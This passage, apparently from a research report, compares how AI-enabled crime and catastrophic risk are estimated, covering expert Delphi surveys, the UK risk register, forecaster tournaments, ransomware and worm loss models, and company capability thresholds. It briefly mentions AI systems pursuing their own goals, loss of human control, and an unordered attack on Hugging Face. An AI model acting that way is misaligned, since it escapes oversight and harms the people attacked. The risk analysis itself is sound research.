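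Two of the three kinds of scenario discussed in Arizona ranked in the middle, while attacks on automation ranked near the top. Caldwell and colleagues also suggested using the scores to look for crimes that are very harmful but fairly easy to defeat. Driverless vehicles used as weapons fit this description, since the barriers that stop ordinary lorries also stop driverless ones.

### How that ranking looks now

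Later evidence supports the workshop's high rankings for impersonation and phishing. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes a substantial acceleration in AI-enabled crime, most evident in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child sexual abuse material. None of the workshop's 18 categories specifically covered child sexual abuse material.

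Learning-based cyberattacks now look ranked too low. The participants mainly doubted whether such attacks were achievable, but by 2025 a state-sponsored group was using an AI agent to work on several targets at once. These attacks already scored high for harm and profit, so a better score for achievability would raise their rank under the workshop's formula. The case for ranking market bombing higher is weaker. A false news story can cause a brief market fall at little cost, but someone who wants to bring down a financial system by trading still needs a lot of money and a good idea of how everyone else will react.

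The list also includes only scenarios with a criminal, so even a rescored version would leave out an attack that nobody ordered, like the one on Hugging Face.

News may also have influenced the ranking. During the workshop, a story broke that OpenAI had built a text generator it considered too dangerous to release, and the researchers mention it in support of the high achievability score for fake news. They acknowledge that current events shaped the discussions, and that terms such as "harm" and "profit" are hard to apply to both terrorism and embezzlement.

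### The 2026 survey

The MIT survey asked experts for probabilities instead of positions on a board. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries. The survey was a *Delphi study*, in which experts give estimates, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds were in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

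The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under 10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | 10,000 to 1 million |
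| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | 1 million to 100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | 100 million to 10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | 100 billion or more |

The full scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, privacy and democracy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, experts who expected several kinds of harm had to choose the highest level that applied. A loss of 50 billion dollars, five times the cost of NotPetya, falls into a gap between the top two levels. The researchers created this gap after a trial run, when they raised the catastrophic threshold from 10 billion dollars because some risks already cost more than that every year.

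The experts assessed the risks under two possible futures. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
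|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 5 to 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With mitigations, five were still above 10 percent: the three in the table, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). All 24 remained at 5 percent or more.

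The risks rank differently from column to column. Competitive dynamics is level with cyberattacks on average severity but ranks below environmental harm once mitigations are in place. Differences of a few hundredths of a point in severity are not meaningful, and the intervals for catastrophe overlap heavily. The survey also asked everyone to name the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 percent. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but twentieth for severity.

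Weapons and cyberattacks therefore rank at or near the top on every measure. This is probably the survey's most dependable result for the scenarios considered here, because it holds across different ways of asking the question.

The experts also rated 14 sectors of the economy, and judged information, finance and national security the most exposed. They considered national security extremely vulnerable to weapons and cyberattacks, and finance highly vulnerable to fraud, to security flaws in AI systems and to AI failures. Utilities share a category with shops and transport companies, so the ratings can't show how exposed the experts thought power grids and water systems were.

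### What the 21 percent includes

The 21 percent figure for weapons and cyberattacks includes autonomous weapons and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it should not be read as the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack. An expert who feared only an engineered pandemic could give the same answer as one who feared only an attack on the grid.

The 21 percent estimate covers more than mass death. A loss of 100 billion dollars in which nobody died would also qualify, as would some kinds of political harm, although Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* describes a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions".

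The loss may not have to come from a single event. One expert wrote that cyberattacks already did more than enough damage to be catastrophic, and set the threshold at 20 billion dollars a year, or 100 billion over five years. Another made the same argument about scams. This is a reasonable reading, because the question covered harm "over the next 5 years", but it means an expert could forecast catastrophe while expecting only that ordinary crime will continue. A few such answers could raise the average a lot. If one expert in ten gave catastrophe all 100 points and the others gave it 12, the average would be about 21.

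The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes skill at cyberattacks, so an AI-assisted attack could count under both of the top two headings. The researchers warn against combining the figures as if the risks were independent, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), because the same event may be counted in several of them. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe, for example, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent.

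The survey is of little help on market manipulation and self-driving cars because its categories are broad. Manipulation could come under fraud or under the risks of many AI agents interacting, and a car that misreads a sign would come under "lack of capability or robustness", along with every other unreliable system. Saeri and colleagues chose broad categories because finer ones would have made a long survey unmanageable. SaferAI asked much narrower questions in its smaller Delphi study on cyberattacks.

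The answers also predate most of the evidence on AI and hacking. The last round ended in November 2025, before Mythos Preview, the experimental worms and the break-in at Hugging Face. These events would probably raise the experts' estimates for cyberattacks, although none came close to the survey's threshold.

### Who was asked

The 272 participants gave probabilities only for risks they said they knew about. Only 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 in environmental harm. The 95 percent intervals show how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but not whether such experts are right.

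Experts may overrate the dangers they study, and some of the participants had asked to take part. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and those who found the subject urgent may have been the most likely to reply. About 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limitations but argue that people without specialist knowledge would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart.

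That defends the order better than it defends the percentages. If every specialist doubled the true probability, the ranking would still be right even though all the figures were wrong. The ranking would be distorted only if some groups exaggerated more than others, which is possible when different people rate different risks. The question about top concerns partly checks for this, since all 272 could choose from the whole list, and weapons and cyberattacks still came first.

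The comparison between the two futures is less dependable because the researchers deliberately kept the description of mitigations short. One expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another an international treaty. The drop from 21 to 12 percent shows that the experts think some form of mitigation would help, but it doesn't show which measures they had in mind.

### A government's register

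The UK government published its own ranking, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. It has 95 entries, from pandemics to power cuts. For each, officials describe a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to guidance to officials, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this avoids comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others.

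Officials then place each scenario on a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives five bands of likelihood: below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, and above 25. Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic).

Bands make a grid easy to read but can put risks in the wrong order. This can happen, for example, when a planner multiplies the likelihood and impact scores, as many organisations do, and a "moderate" impact means 41 to 200 deaths while a "catastrophic" one means more than 1,000.

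| | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths | Likelihood score × impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 6% | 50 | 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Attack B | 0.9% | 100,000 | 900 | 2 × 5 = 10 |

Attack A gets the higher score, although attack B would kill 300 times as many people on average. This happens because the top band has no upper limit, so 1,001 deaths and a million deaths both score five points. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that a risk matrix can rank risks less accurately than chance when the rarer risks are also the more harmful ones, as they tend to be among catastrophic scenarios.

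The British grid shows the chance of an accident over five years but the chance of an attack over only two, because attackers' intentions and abilities change quickly. A cyberattack with a 4 percent chance in two years would have about a 10 percent chance in five if the risk stayed constant. The grid therefore places it one band lower than an accident that is equally likely over the same period.

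A scenario's rating also depends on how officials divide risks into entries. The Record reports that an earlier edition of the UK's National Risk Register rated a failure of the national grid as catastrophic and noted that a cyberattack could cause it, while separate entries for cyberattacks had only moderate impact. The 2026 edition similarly rates a failure of water infrastructure as catastrophic, but gives a new entry for a cyberattack on water infrastructure a moderate impact and a 5 to 25 percent likelihood, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

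The lower rating makes some sense, because the cyber entry imagines an attack on one water company. But less than two weeks after the register came out, attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota within two days. The attacks suggest that one company is too small a target for a reasonable worst case, though they don't show that the impact score is too low, because few residents lost their water.

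AI is not on the grid. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government assesses chronic risks, which are long-term problems such as climate change, separately and by a different method. Departments must explain how AI could worsen the sudden events on the grid. This is reasonable for AI that helps a hacker, since the blackout is the same whoever planned it. It works less well for an attack that nobody ordered, because departments that think about hostile states and criminals may never consider one.

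Departments also assess the risks they are responsible for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). A department might overrate a risk to win funding or underrate it to look well prepared. Panels of outside experts review the assessments, which should catch the worst cases of both.

The government's best defence of the register is that it is meant to help people prepare for consequences that many events share, not to predict events. A hospital generator, for example, is just as useful in a storm as in a cyberattack. A rough order is enough for that purpose, but not for deciding how much to spend on preventing one particular catastrophe, especially one so extreme that the rules for a reasonable worst case exclude it.

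### Experts and trained forecasters

*Superforecasters* are people who have done unusually well in tournaments for predicting political and economic events, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts, some of whom specialized in AI, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments over several months and could revise their forecasts. The table gives the median forecasts about AI. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within a five-year period.

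| Event caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.4% |

The experts' estimate for 2030 is 35 times the superforecasters', and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. In a later project, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss their differences for several weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

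These numbers don't contradict the MIT survey, whose death threshold is 800 times lower and which also counts events that cause only financial loss. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or 200 billion dollars in losses, and find them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude". That isn't very reassuring, because 2 percent and 21 percent are roughly an order of magnitude apart, and a government might respond quite differently to each.

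The superforecasters' record of being right is a weak reason to prefer their estimates, because nobody has a record on events that have never happened and the superforecasters' recent record on AI is poor. In 2022 they gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both estimates were far too low, although the experts' was somewhat closer. Accurate forecasts of AI progress in mathematics don't guarantee accurate forecasts of disasters, which also depend on what attackers want and how well defenders respond.

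Waiting until 2030 won't settle the argument either. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe by that year a 21 percent chance and another gives it 2 percent. If none happens, the first person will have given that outcome a 79 percent chance and the second 98 percent, so the result favours the second by only about 1.2 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the first by more than ten to one, but by then it would be too late to use the forecast to prevent it.

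Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. They still note that many safety frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and they cite rules for dams. Engineers who assess a dam can use records of earlier failures and tests of its materials. The 10 percent figure for AI has no comparable support, so exceeding the limit is weaker evidence of danger than it would be for a dam. But the lack of a track record is no reason to assume that the true risk is low. If the true figure were only a fifth of the experts' estimate, weapons and cyberattacks would still have about a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

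The survey's lower severity levels offer a better test of the experts' estimates. The experts also gave probabilities for losses of 100 million to 10 billion dollars, which are common enough that several should occur by 2030. If these estimates for severe harm prove accurate, there will be more reason to trust the ones for catastrophe, but checking them will first require establishing which losses AI caused.

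## How expected losses are estimated

Each expert in the MIT survey estimated the probability of catastrophe privately, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the average. A risk model makes the reasoning visible by splitting a scenario into quantities and combining them, so anyone who doubts the result can point to the quantity that seems wrong.

### A scenario as a multiplication

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which SaferAI published in December 2025, estimates the loss from one kind of cyberattack as

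expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success

"Expected" here means the average over many possible years, which may differ a lot from the loss in any one of them.

Suppose 50 gangs each attack four companies a year. In each attack, the gang must get in, take control of the network and lock the data. The chances of success at these steps are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, each assuming that the earlier steps worked. An attack therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.05, and the 200 attacks produce 10 successes a year on average. If each success causes a loss of 2 million dollars, the expected loss is 20 million dollars a year.

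If AI raises each of the six factors by 30 percent, the loss rises from 20 million dollars to about 97 million (20 million × 1.3⁶). If defenders then cut the chance of each of the three steps by a fifth, the loss falls to about 49 million. Errors multiply too, so an analyst who overestimates all six factors by 30 percent gets an answer nearly five times too high.

Murray and colleagues give a more general version for events without an attacker, which multiplies how often a chain of events starts by the chance that it runs to the end and the harm if it does. Suppose a driverless-car company sends out 50 updates a year, one in 1,000 contains a dangerous fault, and one in ten of those faults gets past a staged release. If each fault that gets past does $2 billion of damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. The method suits market crashes less well, because the damage depends on how much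 traders have borrowed and how they react to one another's sales.

### A ransomware estimate in detail

SaferAI's most detailed example concerns gangs of about ten people who break into small companies through flaws in their public web software, then steal and lock their data. The researchers began with roughly 700 ransomware groups and individuals. They assumed that 200 were gangs of this size, that 40 percent of these gangs attacked small companies, that 40 percent of those gangs both stole and locked data, and that 29 percent of that smaller group got in through software flaws. That left about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

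Each gang is estimated to make 200 attempts a year, each with a 6.4 percent chance of success. The chance is low because an attempt must get through nine uncertain steps, even though the odds at each step are at least even. A successful attempt causes an estimated 815,000 dollars in damage, four fifths of it recovery costs and the rest ransom. Multiplying the total number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success gives an expected loss of about 102 million dollars a year.

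The researchers also scaled up their ransom figures to cover all the attackers they thought were active. The result was about 600 million dollars a year, reasonably close to the 813 million that the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis reported for 2024. This supports the overall scale but not the separate factors, since twice as many gangs each making half as many attempts would produce the same total.

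### Adding AI to the estimate

SaferAI built nine such models, covering attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each starts from a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. To estimate how AI changes the baseline, the researchers used scores on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. A typical question was how likely a gang would be to complete a certain step if its AI could solve puzzles up to a certain difficulty.

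The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine of them answered these questions for the small-company ransomware model in a two-round Delphi study. That model alone required about 50 estimates, so repeating the study for the other eight models would have taken too long. For those, the researchers used five simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked their answers for implausible values.

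The researchers combined the answers using *Monte Carlo sampling*. A computer picks a value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. This gives a spread of possible losses instead of one number. The table shows the simulated experts' results for ransomware against small companies.

| AI available to attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
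|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | 8.8 million dollars | 103 million | 1.75 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks | 30 million | 196 million | 2.9 billion |

The high estimate in the top row is about 200 times the low one. The most likely value, 103 million, isn't comparable to the baseline of 102 million, although the two numbers are almost identical. The baseline is the product of best guesses, whereas the most likely value in such a lopsided distribution is well below the average.

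In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raised the average estimated loss, with the largest increase in phishing. No single factor explained the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. The estimated loss fell in the other two models, which covered state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the high values that had raised the baseline's average. The two declines may therefore be due more to how the simulated experts made their estimates than to how AI affects attackers.

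The one model that both groups assessed shows how far the simulated experts can be trusted.

| What they estimated | Simulated experts compared with humans |
|---|---|
| Chance of completing a step | Within 6 percent on average, and never more than 15 percent apart |
| Attackers, attempts and damage | Up to 70 percent lower |
| Total increase in loss from AI | Much smaller, sometimes by more than a factor of ten |
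| Extreme losses as AI improves | No clear trend, whereas humans gave them more weight |

The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though the question stated that it could solve the easier ones too. Humans also made mistakes. One person's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because they hadn't noticed the baseline.

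*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports encouraging results from simulated panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks, where researchers can check the answers. Nobody can look up how many criminals a better model would attract, and SaferAI's simulated experts disagreed most with human experts on this kind of question.

SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions and considers the results more useful for comparisons, such as which attacks defenders should worry about first. Even comparisons need care, because eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts. The models also leave out new defences and are based on attackers having AI without working safeguards, so the estimates are too high where safeguards hold. However, the best AI models have become much better at hacking since SaferAI did this work.

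### Asking about the parts or the whole

One commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, argued that it would be better to ask experts to estimate the total damage directly. The model treats its factors as independent, so it doesn't account for more people attempting attacks as they become more profitable, or for defenders spending more on protection as losses mount. The researchers accepted this criticism but replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind. They had not yet compared the two approaches.

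Halstead and Righetti (2026) used both in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the research organisation GovAI. The study covers worms that lock or destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. They asked small panels of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose that an open-weight AI without safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop exploits good enough for such a worm in three months of full-time work.

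| Question about 2026 | Group | No further AI progress | With the new ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least 10 billion dollars | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | 15 billion dollars | 67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | 10 billion | 33 billion |

A model that multiplied attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage gave a smaller increase of roughly 1 to 10 billion dollars a year, but it counted only the first major worm.

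The direct answers about total damage look too high. Worms of this kind had cost only about 1 billion dollars a year since 2009, and Halstead and Righetti found a baseline of 10 to 15 billion implausible. The experts' own 12 percent chance of a 10-billion-dollar worm implied an expected loss of only about 2.4 billion from the first one. These discrepancies weaken the case for asking experts directly about the total. The estimates of relative increase agree much better, and every row of the table shows a three- to fivefold rise.

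The experts thought AI would reach the assumed ability in the early 2030s. Halstead and Righetti now think that estimate is too late, and can't rule out that a model like Mythos Preview would already qualify if anyone could download it without safeguards.

### Why averages mislead about catastrophes

Very unlikely events can dominate an expected loss. The median expert in the worm study gave a 0.095 percent chance that worms would cause between 1 and 10 trillion dollars of damage in 2026, even without further AI progress. That chance adds between 0.95 and 9.5 billion dollars to the expected loss. The same expert's 20 percent chance of damage between 100 million and 1 billion dollars adds at most 0.2 billion. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether an expert gives a chance of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, and few people can tell those apart by intuition.

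An average also doesn't show whether to prepare for frequent small losses or rare large ones. A loss of $100 million every year and a loss of $100 billion once in 1,000 years both average $100 million a year. Companies can budget for the yearly loss, but the rare one could bankrupt many of them at once. The rare loss may also be missing from past data, because a 50-year record has about a 95 percent chance of not including one.

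Statisticians often describe large losses with a *power law*, in which the chance of a loss of at least *x* is proportional to x^(−b). The exponent *b* determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If *b* is 1, losses ten times as large are a tenth as frequent. If *b* is 0.7, they are about a fifth as frequent, because 10^(−0.7) is roughly 0.2.

Halstead and Righetti count two worms since 2009 that did at least $1 billion of damage, which implies about a 13 percent chance of such a worm per year. The table extends that rate to larger losses.

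| Loss of at least | Yearly chance if b = 1 | Yearly chance if b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion dollars | 13% | 13% |
| 10 billion | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 100 billion | 0.13%, or once in 770 years | 0.52%, or once in 190 years |

A modest change in the exponent makes the 100-billion-dollar worm four times as frequent. The estimate also depends on the starting point. One of the two worms, NotPetya, cost about 10 billion dollars, which suggests a yearly chance of around 6 percent for a worm that costly. From that starting point, the yearly chance of a 100-billion-dollar worm is 0.6 percent with an exponent of 1 and 1.2 percent with an exponent of 0.7. Across these starting points and exponents, the estimates differ by a factor of nine, even without any effect from AI. If AI tripled the frequency of the largest worms, the estimates would range from about 0.4 to 3.6 percent a year.

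Two worms are too few to estimate the exponent, so researchers study more common losses. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of people whose personal data was lost in each incident. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found exponents below 1 for financial losses in most business sectors from 2008 to 2020. Both results are good reasons not to assume that very large losses are negligible, although neither directly measures the worldwide cost of a worm.

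The average of a pure power law is infinite when the exponent is 1 or less. At 0.7, for example, losses ten times larger are a fifth as frequent, so each tenfold step up in size adds twice as much to the average as the step before. Real losses have a limit, which makes the average finite, but its value depends on where the analyst sets that limit. With the rates in the table, the expected loss from events of 1 to 100 billion dollars is about 0.6 billion dollars a year for an exponent of 1 and 0.9 billion for 0.7. Raising the upper limit to 10 trillion dollars increases these figures to 1.2 and 4.5 billion.

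A fairly low limit is plausible for worms because they run out of vulnerable machines, and security software may stop them before then. Halstead and Righetti think worse versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have done about 100 billion dollars of damage, and they take 150 billion as a rough upper bound today. If they are right, the power law probably overstates the chance of losses reaching 100 billion, because it allows for far larger ones.

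Analysts also often use a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) notes that this formula has the opposite fault and understates the most extreme cyber losses. SaferAI's method has a similar weakness because experts give a range around an average and may not think about the rarest outcomes. None of its nine models involves a worm, and its largest blackout affects about a million customers, compared with 93 million people in the Lloyd's scenario. The models are therefore better suited to common crimes than to catastrophes.

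A more informative result would be a *loss exceedance curve*, which gives the chance that losses will exceed any given amount. A government could then see the chance of losing more than $100 billion separately from the cost of everyday crime. The estimates for rare, very large losses would still be uncertain, but people could examine and dispute them.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

AI companies mostly decide when to add safeguards without estimating losses. They set *capability thresholds*, which are abilities that require the company to take certain precautions once a model has them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of three companies.

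| Company and version | Threshold for cyber risk |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets |
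| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None; an earlier version had postponed the decision |

Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm but gives no figure. Some companies use numbers, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Magic, which develops AI for programming, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. Meta's framework refers to flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. An early OpenAI draft proposed a threshold of doubling an attacker's productivity, but the company dropped that threshold. These numbers are easier to test than words such as "severe", but they measure help to an attacker rather than harm to victims.

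The best argument for capability thresholds is that a company can test a model before releasing it. AISI could measure whether GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated network without knowing how many criminals would want to do the same. Thresholds also give quick answers, which matters when models improve within months, and they work for dangers too poorly understood to quantify. Anterola and colleagues also tried to estimate expected harm from biological misuse, but found too little evidence to support a number.

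The case for estimating risk is that the same ability can cause very different amounts of harm. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying the expected harm by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access, less for access limited to approved users, and possibly more for an open-weight release. A test of ability alone can't show this difference, how much a safeguard reduces the harm, or whether that reduction is enough.

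Defenders use the same abilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a joint report from AI companies, says firms must also weigh the benefits to defenders. A risk estimate could in principle subtract the attacks that defenders prevent.

The estimates are still very rough. Anterola and colleagues start from a yearly cybercrime cost of 500 billion dollars, with a 90 percent interval of 100 billion to 1 trillion. If a model increased that cost by 1 percent, the added harm could be between 1 and 10 billion dollars a year. They describe their other inputs as illustrative. A company that wanted to release a model could choose favourable values from such ranges and still appear rigorous. But companies can also interpret vague thresholds in their own favour, since they usually decide what counts as "reasonably" well protected.

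Supporters of risk estimates point to nuclear power, where the first attempt was also rough. In 1979 the US regulator partly rejected its own 1975 reactor study. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults added more risk than the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such faults. Regulators now use a benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Jackson and colleagues caution that nobody can specify and bound the ways a general-purpose AI model might fail, as nuclear engineers can for a reactor. The European Union's code of practice for such models already asks companies to estimate risk using "state of the art" methods, but it doesn't define them and experts don't agree on what they are.

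For now, capability thresholds seem the better way to decide when precautions must begin, because a reliable loss estimate could take years. They are much less useful for choosing the precautions. Halstead and Righetti asked their panels about keeping the model on the company's servers with safeguards, and about giving defenders four months of access before an open-weight release. The median respondents thought either precaution would reduce the risk of a 10-billion-dollar worm, but people disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be enough to patch so many flaws, and Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws supports their doubt.
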